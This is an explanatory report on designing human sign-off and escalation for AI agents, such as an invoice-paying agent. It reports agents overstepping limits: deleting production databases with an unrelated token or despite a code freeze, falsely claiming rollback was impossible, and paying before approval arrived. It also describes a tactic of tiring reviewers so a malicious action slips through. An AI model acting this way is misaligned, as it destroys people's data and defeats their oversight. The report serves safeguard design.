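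The choice of buttons also matters. LangChain's toolkit offers approve, edit, reject and respond. "Respond" is meant for answering questions the agent asks the user. If a manager used it to refuse a payment by typing "don't pay this", the software would pass the message to the agent as the result of a successful payment.

An "always approve" option covers more than the request on screen. OpenAI explains that in its toolkit an approval normally covers a single tool call, but this option also approves every later call of the same tool in that run. A manager who approved one $75,000 payment this way would also have approved every later payment in that run, whatever the amount or recipient. AWS recommends limiting standing permissions to a specific command, resource or form of argument, and excluding risky actions or asking for confirmation again at regular intervals.

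### Carrying out the decision

Once the manager accepts, the system should make the payment with the same supplier, account and amount that appeared on the screen. *Agent-First Tool API* proposes saving the complete tool call before asking for approval, then executing that saved copy. If the agent composed the payment again after approval, it might produce a different one.

A saved copy keeps the arguments from changing, but the circumstances can still change. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which an invoice is approved, but the company blocks the supplier before the system acts on the approval. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar problem in a simulated bank. They approved a transfer on the condition that a minimum reserve stayed in the account, then let another payment go through first. With each of three models, the transfer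 went ahead in all four runs and broke the condition. A course at UT Austin teaches that an approval should lapse when its contents, target or preconditions change, and that the software should check them again just before the action runs.

An approval should also work only once. If the bank receives a payment but its reply gets lost, a system that tries again may pay twice. EffectMatch, the software built by Zhang and colleagues, marks the approval as used before it sends anything, and stops if it cannot determine the outcome. It also compares the changes the action makes with those the company approved. If marking an invoice as paid also triggers an unapproved notification, EffectMatch cancels both before they become permanent.

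In a test with 12 business tasks, EffectMatch blocked the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault, without blocking any correct execution. But it can prevent a wrong result only when the database can hold changes for inspection. Once a payment has left for an outside bank, the software can flag a mismatch and halt the steps that depend on the payment, but it is too late to stop the payment itself.

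A workflow can also carry out an action after a person has refused it. Deng and colleagues tested public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting business applications, by running each with an approval and with a refusal. Of 59 comparable workflows, 4 carried out the action after a refusal. Three never checked the answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed the path for refusals but recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so someone who only checked for its presence would have passed them. The researchers chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so the result does not show how common the fault is.

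Software can also lose an approval. When Deng and colleagues paused and resumed work in CrewAI, another agent toolkit, half of the 672 approved actions never ran, even though the software had kept the approvals and the business data. All 672 refusals worked. Repairing how the toolkit restored unfinished work fixed every missing action. Losing an approval is safer than ignoring a refusal, but a manager who approved a payment may not learn that it never ran until the supplier complains. If someone then pays by hand, the original payment must not also go through later.

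The models performed better than the software in this study. Across 300 refusals, no model carried out the forbidden action, and the models completed 293 of 300 approved actions. GPT-6.1 Sol had no violations in 100 refusals here but 13 in 63 attempts in Rupawalla's bank test. The tests differ in many ways, but the bank agent had to request approval and wait for it during a longer task, and models may be worse at waiting for approval than at obeying a clear refusal.

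### Recording the decision

AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the action, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the answer. Hundreds of very quick answers in the log can show that the reviewer has stopped reading the requests.

The log should also contain the details the reviewer saw. Cloudflare's sample has columns for the workflow, decision, person, time and reason, but none for the amount or account. Cloudflare calls the log immutable, but the sample creates an ordinary database table, so a company using it has to restrict who can change it. The code logs the approval before it releases the action, so an entry shows only that someone approved the payment, which may still have failed. The UT Austin course recommends also recording the predicted effects, the conditions rechecked at execution and the effects observed afterwards.

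Many approvals happen elsewhere, such as in a chat message where the manager writes "fine, go ahead". If the payment system cannot look up that message, it has to rely on whoever reports it, which may be the agent. LangChain advises developers who use an outside approval system to check that system when the user returns, and not to treat the return itself as approval. If the approval is still pending, the agent should go back to waiting.

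An outside auditor may not want to rely on the company's own log. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a signed record that ties a person's approval to one exact action and others can verify independently. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted internet standard.

### What the toolkit supplies and what the organisation decides

Cloudflare separates three places where an agent can pause. The maker of an outside tool can ask the user for more information, a pause that usually lasts minutes. A workflow can hold a whole task, such as an expense claim, for months. Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools, can stop before one call and show its exact arguments. A workflow suits the $75,000 payment best because the manager is not sitting in front of the agent.

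| Mechanism | What the reviewer can do | How long it waits | What the organisation has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon user confirmation | Accept or refuse | As long as the company's application allows | Approval screen, time limit, escalation |
| Amazon return of control | Accept, edit or refuse, if the application offers it | As long as the company's application allows | The same, plus checking and executing the final request |
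| Cloudflare workflow | Accept or refuse, with a reason | Months or longer, unless the developer sets a limit | Authorised approvers, working reminders and escalation |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | Accept or refuse one call | Until an expiry time the developer sets | Choice of tools that need approval, approval screen |
| LangChain | Accept, edit, refuse or answer a question | Indefinitely | Lasting storage, authorised approvers, time limit |
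| OpenAI's toolkit | Accept or refuse one call, or all later calls of that tool in the run | As long as the company keeps the saved work | Storage, approval screen, authorised approvers, time limit |

The toolkits are good at pausing and resuming, which is the tedious part to program. The company still has to decide which payments need approval, who may approve them, what those people see and what happens when they don't answer. If it uses several toolkits, it also has to keep these rules consistent. Microsoft describes current controls as scattered across agents' instructions, toolkit functions and application code. A company can avoid some of this problem by having the payment system check for a valid approval, because the check then applies whichever agent sends the payment.

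Before using an approval step, the company can test it as Deng and colleagues did. It can submit the same payment twice in a test system, approve one submission and refuse the other, and then check the payment records. The approved payment should appear exactly once, with the right amount and account, and the refused one should not appear.

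## Which actions should require sign-off?

An accounts department could require approval for every email its invoice agent sends, or only for payments above $50,000. The right choice depends on how much harm an action could do, how likely the harm is, and whether a reviewer would notice it in time.

### What makes an action risky

Whether an action should require sign-off depends first on whether anyone can undo it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change is harder to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale. For example, a clerk can delete a mistaken purchase order from the company's own system in seconds, but the supplier may already have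 started work on it.

Reach matters because one command can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. A wrong payment date for all 400 of a company's suppliers could take a week to sort out. An agent can also affect people who never asked it for anything. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, without the user's explicit approval. The agent could not reverse the removal.

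Actions with effects outside the organisation are harder to correct. A company can tell its own staff to delete a misdirected price list, but it can only ask a competitor to do so. IMDA also points out that contact with outside systems makes agents more vulnerable to attack, since content from those systems can carry instructions meant to mislead the agents.

Rules about payments are easy to write because software can compare an amount with a limit. But thieves who know the limit can split a large payment into several small ones, so a company needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment.

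Changes to access rights may do no harm by themselves, but they determine what the agent or an intruder can do next. If an agent can add itself to the list of approvers, the other approval steps no longer protect the company.

Read-only access isn't always safe, because reading sensitive data can itself be harmful. IMDA considers the risk higher if the agent can keep such data in memory between sessions.

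Some actions affect a person's rights or livelihood, such as rejecting a job applicant or refusing an insurance claim. The company may lose almost nothing by getting these wrong, so if it considers only its own costs, it will review them too little. In one of IMDA's examples, Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, but people do the final validation and approval. The law also reserves some decisions for people, as a later section explains.

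Finally, an unfamiliar action is more likely to be a mistake, even if it would do no more damage than a familiar one. IMDA suggests requiring approval when an agent opens a database outside its usual work, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the invoice agent, the obvious example is the first payment to an account.

### How published schemes sort actions

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* proposes three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while notifying an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions require explicit approval before they run.

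Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as an example, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, go ahead without an engineer. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who asked for help confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

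The two schemes disagree about the most dangerous actions. Amazon's scheme would let an agent release new software if a person approved, whereas at Dayos an engineer has to release it. Amazon's scheme also lets medium-risk actions run with a notice, while Dayos requires an engineer's approval for them.

Dayos's question about whether a person could realistically review the work may explain part of the difference. If nobody can judge a security change from the information on the screen, requiring approval adds little protection, so it makes sense not to let the agent make that change at all.

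*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies, is stricter than both.

 

The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it also calls for human approval where "the cost of error is high", such as for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The two recommendations are compatible if the approvals are for rare, dangerous steps within an otherwise low-risk task, but a company that followed the first one strictly would not use agents for payments at all.

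The schemes also work poorly for actions that are irreversible but trivial. Amazon sends every irreversible action to a reviewer, and IMDA counts sending communications and making payments as irreversible. If a company took both literally, someone would have to approve each email thanking a supplier for an invoice. Amazon itself warns that uniform oversight creates bottlenecks for routine work, so it makes more sense to weigh both reversibility and the size of the possible loss.

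Reversibility can also understate an action's risk. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, but if a reset lets an impostor into an employee's mailbox, resetting the password again can't undo what the impostor has read.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help with actions whose losses a company can express in money. It needs six estimates:

- **p**: the chance that the action is harmful
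- **q**: the catch rate
- **L**: the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- **c**: the cost of one review
- **r**: the false-refusal rate
- **b**: the cost of one false refusal

Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With a review, some harmful actions still get through, and the expected loss falls to p·(1 − q)·L. The review therefore saves p·q·L on average. It costs c each time, plus (1 − p)·r·b for the sound actions it blocks. The company should ask for sign-off when:

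**p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·r·b**

Suppose a review costs €3, reviewers wrongly block 5% of sound actions, and each false refusal costs €20. These numbers are only illustrations, as are the chances of harm in the table:

| | Payment to changed bank details | Same payment, lower catch rate | Customer refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (L) | €40,000 | €40,000 | €40 |
| Chance of harm (p) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
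| Catch rate (q) | 50% | 13.6% | 50% |
| Average saving from review | €100 | €27 | €0.20 |
| Average cost of review | about €4 | about €4 | about €4 |

Reviewing the payment is clearly worthwhile, but reviewing the refund costs about twenty times what it saves. Even at the 13.6% catch rate from the research covered in "How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?", the payment review saves almost seven times what it costs.

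The expected loss on the payment is €200 without a review and €173 with a reviewer who has a 13.6% catch rate. The review is therefore not sufficient by itself, and the company would still want another safeguard, such as a call to the supplier.

The formula also gives the payment size below which a review isn't worth its cost. With a 0.5% chance of harm, that size is about €1,600 if reviewers catch half of the bad payments, and about €5,900 if they catch 13.6%. A company with less reliable reviewers should therefore ask them about fewer small payments. Those payments still need protection, and a cheap automatic check or a cap on the daily total may protect them better than a reviewer would.

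Nobody knows the exact chance of harm, but for large payments a rough estimate is often enough. If reviewers catch half of harmful payments, reviewing the €40,000 payment is worthwhile if more than about one in 5,000 such payments is harmful.

False refusals can make a review cost more than it saves. If blocking a sound payment makes a supplier stop a delivery, at a cost of €2,000 instead of €20, the average cost of the review rises to about €102, slightly more than the saving. Before giving up the review, it would be sensible to make false refusals rarer or cheaper, for example by resolving doubtful payments the same day.

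The formula treats each review as independent of the others. But the catch rate may fall as prompts multiply, so an unnecessary prompt can also make reviewers less likely to catch problems when a prompt is necessary. The next section discusses this effect.

### Losses a company cannot bear

Averages are a good guide only if the company survives the bad outcomes. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a €5 million loss that would bankrupt the company. Under the formula, a review is clearly worthwhile, because it saves an average of €250 per action if it catches half of the errors. But the yearly chance of bankruptcy would still be about 5%, down from about 10% without the review.

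For losses like this, the company should prohibit the action or make the loss technically impossible. It could give the agent credentials that cannot delete records, or ask its bank to cap the total the agent can send each day. A cap limits the damage even if the agent, the reviewer and the approval software all fail at once.

IMDA similarly prefers blocking a tool with access controls to telling the agent not to use it. The agent must not be able to change those controls.

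### Sorting the invoice agent's actions

A company might divide the invoice agent's work like this:

| Treatment | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Reading invoices in a dedicated mailbox, matching them to orders, drafting bookings | Clerks can correct drafts, and nothing leaves the company |
| Run and notify | Emailing a known address about a discrepancy; small payments to unchanged accounts, up to a daily total | Losses are small, and a short delay lets a clerk intervene |
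| Approve | Larger payments to unchanged accounts, adding a supplier, sending documents to a new address | Mistakes are costly or hard to take back |
| Approve by two people | Changing a supplier's bank details, making the first payment to the new account | One false change can redirect every later payment |
| Never | Changing its own permissions or limits, deleting payment records, exceeding the bank's daily cap | These would disable other safeguards or risk an unbearable loss |

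The mailbox in the first row should contain only invoices. If the agent could also read salary letters or legal advice there, reading the mailbox would no longer be harmless.

A notice helps only if someone reads it in time to stop or undo the action.

A second approver is useful if they check something new. Two people who each catch half of the false bank changes will together catch 75% if their mistakes are independent. For the €40,000 payment, the second review would cost about €4 and save another €50 on average. But if both people look at the same forged letter, they will tend to make the same mistake, so one of them should call the supplier on a number the company already had.

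### Two deleted databases

The nine-second deletion mentioned earlier happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that on April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 met a mismatch in login credentials while working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

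In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane says the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume holding the live database and its backups. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete data. Railway's API carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, as Abdelwahab confirmed on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

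An approval prompt would have helped only if it stated, from Railway's records, that a live service was using the volume. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with no mention of production, the live system. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, so any summary it gave the approver would probably have repeated the mistake. Crane suggests making a person type the volume's name to confirm, but Aquino reports that the name was the same in staging and production.

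Narrower credentials would have been a better safeguard, depending on what they restricted. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, project or environment. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database, but one for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data unless Railway also let customers restrict which actions a token allowed.

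A recoverable delete would have saved the data regardless of the reviewer's decision or the token's permissions. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for both. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, well within the 48 hours. The rental businesses would still have had an outage, but probably a much shorter one.

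The Replit case from July 2025 began with similar confusion between test and live data. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr reports that he had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin's team had not realised that development and production shared one database.

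The agent then said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but its explanation of its own behaviour deserves little weight because it was so wrong about the rollback.

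An enforced approval step would probably have prevented this deletion. Lemkin had ordered the agent to change nothing, so he had good reason to refuse any change, even one he didn't fully understand. On an ordinary day, he might have approved the same command, believing it affected only test data.

Separate credentials, the solution Replit chose, would have prevented it more reliably. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. The agent can read a copy of this database but cannot modify the original directly. It can still affect live data indirectly, because publishing an app applies structural changes from the development database, such as removing a column. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval.

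Lemkin's database was recoverable, but he got his data back only because he tried the rollback after the agent had told him it wouldn't work. Companies should therefore write down the steps for restoring their data and practise them, so that nobody has to ask the agent during an emergency.

In a third case, human review might have been enough to prevent the damage. Fortune (2026) describes how a mistake in setting up a new laptop led an agent to erase a production system instead of duplicates. The user, Grigorev, recovered the data with help from AWS. He later wrote that letting the agent both make and carry out the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

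### Why people disagree about risk

Colleagues can use the same criteria and still sort actions differently. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or releasing software to a test system. Three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, classified each action as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden.

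Agreement among the cautious, compliance and pragmatic personas had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic persona agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47).

This is weak evidence about how much employees would disagree. Turan deliberately chose many difficult actions and built some disagreement into the test by giving the personas different attitudes to risk. Human reviewers might agree more on an ordinary day's work, or disagree for reasons the personas didn't capture.

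Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for risk. That may be true of some actions, but people can also disagree because they lack a fact. Two engineers who argue about deleting a folder may agree once they learn whether a backup exists. Others will still disagree with all the facts, because they weigh delays and losses differently.

The formula makes the second kind of disagreement visible because people must put numbers on losses and false refusals to use it. Turan, for example, set a penalty of 1 for a needless prompt, 5 for missing an action that needed approval, and 50 for missing an action that should have been forbidden. With these numbers, the policy with the lowest total penalty for the AI model that rated the actions was to send almost everything to a person. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed the result.

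This is another reason to set permissions as a team, as Wu and colleagues recommend, and to include the people responsible for payments, security and customers.

### Rules that users write themselves

Letting users write their own rules might respect these differences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

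One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Participants who wrote rules blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything and 54% in the group with the model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule-writing group and the group that reviewed everything remained statistically reliable. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

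Participants postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When prompted, they often said yes. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The approval rate may be high partly because people who chose "never" didn't see the prompts. They had blocked the actions in advance, and might also have refused them at a prompt. But this can't explain the whole result, because the group blocked less even when Yan counted those automatic refusals.

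Private information is the clearest example. None of the agent's tasks required it, so a "never" rule would have blocked all the unwanted access without interfering with the work. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 later let the agent read private messages. But they had written the rule without knowing what the agent would request.

Unwanted actions in this study were not necessarily harmful. For example, the agent called the airport to confirm a flight without being asked, and 88% of the people who reviewed every action approved the call. The money and messages were imaginary, so a clerk responsible for real payments might be more careful. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra people for the group that wrote rules, but the result was similar without them.

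Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an employer can't tell from employees' confidence whether their rules protect anything. Yan suggests showing users examples of what each rule would cover and offering narrower choices, such as ones based on the recipient or amount. After approving several routine emails to one supplier, a clerk could allow emails to that address and keep the prompt for new addresses.

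Software also has to identify which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools by their names, descriptions and expected inputs. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. It classified tools by what they could do in general, without looking at the particular request. For a tool such as "update supplier", a rule would also have to check which field the agent is trying to change.

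## When should an agent stop and ask, and whom?

A list of actions that need sign-off answers only part of this question. An agent that copies data from 60 invoices into a spreadsheet may never take an action on the list, yet a mistake in the third invoice can cause errors in all the later work that relies on it. Someone still has to decide how much work the agent should do before a person checks it, and who that person should be.

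### Placing checks in a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, which is how most agents work. When they supervised, they mostly went through the same four stages:

1. **Confirm:** compare the result with what they wanted.
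2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

An extra check in the middle costs one more confirmation, but if something has gone wrong, there is less to diagnose and redo. Zhou and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to the end of the task is:

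**T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error by j) · V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]**

The sum covers every step m, from i+1 to j, where the first error could be. V(x) is the shortest expected time from step x to the end that any placement of later checks can give. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the next check that gives the lowest T.

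With two steps, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the invoice agent first reads a stack of invoices and then builds a payment file from them. A clerk needs 10 seconds to confirm a result and 5 seconds to inspect one step during diagnosis. The agent gets each step right 90% of the time and needs 20 seconds to redo one. We can ignore the time it takes to type a correction, because every error needs one no matter when the clerk checks.

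- Once the clerk has verified step 1, the rest takes (10 + 0.1 × 25) / 0.9 = 13.9 seconds on average. Dividing by 0.9 allows for the redone step going wrong again.
- Checking after each step takes twice that, or 27.8 seconds.
- Checking only at the end takes (10 + 0.1 × 45 + 0.09 × 43.9) / 0.9 = 20.5 seconds.

So the extra check isn't worth it here. It becomes worthwhile if the agent makes more mistakes or its steps take longer:

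| Chance that a step goes right | Time to redo a step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 seconds | 27.8 seconds | **20.5 seconds** |
| 60% | 20 seconds | **66.7 seconds** | 72.0 seconds |
| 90% | 200 seconds | **67.8 seconds** | 80.5 seconds |

These times come on top of the agent's first run, which takes equally long either way.

### How well the timing worked

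Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks placed by the formula and once with a single check at the end. The formula's checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

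The extra checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early and by about 2% when it made one in the middle. When the mistake came late, they made the task 4.5% longer.

The average saving probably overstates what a company would gain today. The researchers planted an error in every run they compared, and when an agent makes no mistakes, extra checks only add time. They also based their success rates, 87.5% to 93% per step, on agents from 2025. At those rates, about a third of the tasks would finish without an error. If each step went right 99% of the time, 85% to 92% would, and the formula would yield fewer checks.

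The formula also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check, but participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study. It also counts only time, which leaves out the main harm of a payment to the wrong account. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that future versions could include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

This kind of scheduling may help most by correcting people's intuitions. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. A company that bases its checks on how hard a task feels could make the same mistake, so it should use its own records of where the agent goes wrong.

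### A reviewer with limited attention

Each check also uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan modelled this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then gets worse:

**reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))**

Here n is the number of the current review. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. At the 45th review, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, so the reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous action. From the 65th review on, reliability stays at its floor of 0.2.

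Turan applied this to the 125 coding actions described earlier. Software scored each action for risk, allowed those below a threshold and referred the rest to the simulated reviewer. With C at 25, the best policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Referring everything let 57% through, because the reviewer was exhausted for much of the list. The best policy also let fewer dangerous actions through than referring everything when the reviewer tired sooner (56% against 69% with C at 10) or later (22% against 39% with C at 50).

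No people took part in this simulation, and Turan says the curve's shape follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Researchers have measured a decline in real reviewers' attention, covered in "How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?", but not this particular curve. The formula also leaves out any recovery after a break. Two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so 64% is not a suitable target.

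The model is more useful for showing how prompts about harmless actions can weaken review. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. If the software refers 88% of routine actions to a reviewer, 50 of them produce 44 reviews. The malicious action is then the 45th, and the reviewer approves it 40% of the time. If the software refers only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 routine actions before the reviewer starts to tire. Referring fewer actions doesn't prevent the attack if the attacker sends enough of them, or if the software scores the malicious action as safe and never refers it.

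The formula also suggests that reviewers would catch many more bad actions if they shared the work. If bad actions were spread evenly over 80 reviews, one person with a capacity of 25 would miss about 36% of them. Two people with 40 reviews each would miss about 6%. Real reviewers won't match these numbers, but an employer can still spread the work by rotating reviewers and reduce it by removing routine prompts.

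If agents asked for approval only before consequential actions, supervisors might get few enough prompts to read them. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the estimate comes from a model that judged each call in isolation, and reversible actions can also do serious harm.

### Approving a plan or approving each action

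An agent can also present its whole plan before starting. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans, though it doesn't prove that they spot more errors in them. Perhaps this is because a plan describes the work in terms of goals, which the user knows about, while a permission request may show a command the user has never seen. Changing a plan also wastes little work because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

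Plans are a good place to catch misunderstandings, which were developers' most common reason for stepping in, according to a survey by Wu and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that checking plans is useful, since catching early errors saved the most time.

A sound plan can still lead to a bad action. "Update supplier records, then pay approved invoices" is a reasonable plan, and a clerk could accept it without knowing that one of the updates came from a forged letter. An agent can also run into something the plan didn't cover. For example, no sensible plan for the PocketOS agent's job would have included deleting a storage volume.

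Plan approval can't replace sign-off for costly actions, but it can reduce the number of other prompts if software can compare the agent's actions with the plan. For example, if the plan is to pay 12 listed invoices totalling €31,400, the software can stop the agent and ask for approval when it tries to make a thirteenth payment or exceed the total. If the plan is written only in prose, a second model has to judge whether each action fits, and it could be wrong.

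### How often agents stop by themselves

Agents sometimes stop to ask when no rule requires it. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more often as tasks got harder, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons for stopping were:

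| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Fewer than a quarter of the stops were about access or approval. Many of the others were about what the user wanted, which only the person who set the task can answer. If a company sent all of an agent's questions to a central approval team, many would go to people who don't know the answer.

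These figures also don't measure how often an agent carried on when it should have stopped. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures.

### What should trigger an escalation

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or knowledge. For the invoice agent, the main triggers might look like this:

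| Trigger | Example | What can detect it | Who should get the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | A payment is above the agent's limit | The payment system | A manager who may approve that amount |
| Conflicting instructions | The order allows 30 days to pay, the contract 60 | Usually the agent | Whoever is responsible for the contract |
| Repeated failure | The bank rejects the same payment three times | A counter in the software | Whoever maintains the bank connection |
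| Low confidence | A supplier changes its invoice layout | Past error rates and the agent's own doubts | A clerk who knows the supplier |

Where possible, ordinary software should decide when an agent must stop and ask. A company can't count on an agent to notice that it lacks authority, because in the simulated bank described earlier, agents sometimes transferred money while their request for approval was still pending. Software can also easily count repeated failures. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and Anthropic says the program returns to manual approvals after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

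Confidence is harder to measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating it from results, starting with a rough success rate and updating it after every success and failure. If the agent has read nine of a supplier's invoices correctly and one incorrectly, the estimate is 90%. If it then gets six of the next ten right because the layout has changed, the estimate falls to 15 out of 20, or 75%. The company could have a clerk check every invoice from that supplier whenever the estimate drops below, say, 85%. This method only works if somebody finds the errors, because an unnoticed mistake counts as a success.

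A company usually has to rely on the agent to report conflicting instructions. If the agent is given two different payment terms and picks one without asking, the software processes it as a normal payment.

Some agents decide which cases people see. Anthropic lists triaging customer service requests among the more autonomous uses it found, along with watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages. If such an agent files a serious complaint as routine, no employee gets a request to approve or refuse that decision. A company can look for these mistakes by having staff read a random sample of the cases the agent closed. It can also give customers a way to reach a person without going through the agent.

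### What the handover should contain

Whoever takes over a case needs to know where to start looking. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study felt confused when checking only at the end because it wasn't clear which step to check. With intermediate checks, people spent 38% less time on each confirmation, since they only had to consider what had happened since the previous check. A handover should therefore mark the last point that a person verified.

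An escalation, like an approval request, should take its facts from the systems the agent used. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' first study was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the activity list recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. A reviewer who had read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

Take a customer who wants a €900 refund for a broken machine when the agent may refund only €200. The service worker who takes over should get:

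- the decision to make and the time by which the customer expects an answer
- the order, the customer's photos and any refunds already paid, from the company's own records
- the full conversation, with anything the agent has promised clearly marked
- what the agent tried and why it stopped
- what the software will do if nobody answers

The agent's promises to customers are easy to overlook. If the agent has told a customer that a refund is on its way, a worker who doesn't know this may contradict it, and the company then has to clear up the contradiction as well as the original problem.

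### Choosing the person, and what to do when nobody answers

The person with the authority to decide does not always know the facts. A finance manager may be allowed to approve a $75,000 payment without knowing whether the goods arrived. In that case, the warehouse should confirm the delivery first, and the manager should see that confirmation with the request.

Knowledge of the task can also make reviewing faster. Most people in Zhou and colleagues' first study went through the agent's steps in order, but two experienced players of the cooking game went straight to the moments that mattered. Two people are very weak evidence, but a clerk who has handled a supplier for years would probably have a similar advantage.

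Reviewers differ in how much risk they accept, which gives an agent, or an impatient employee, a reason to look for a lenient one. The software should therefore choose the reviewer by fixed rules. If one manager refuses a payment and the request later goes to another, the second manager should see the refusal and the reason for it.

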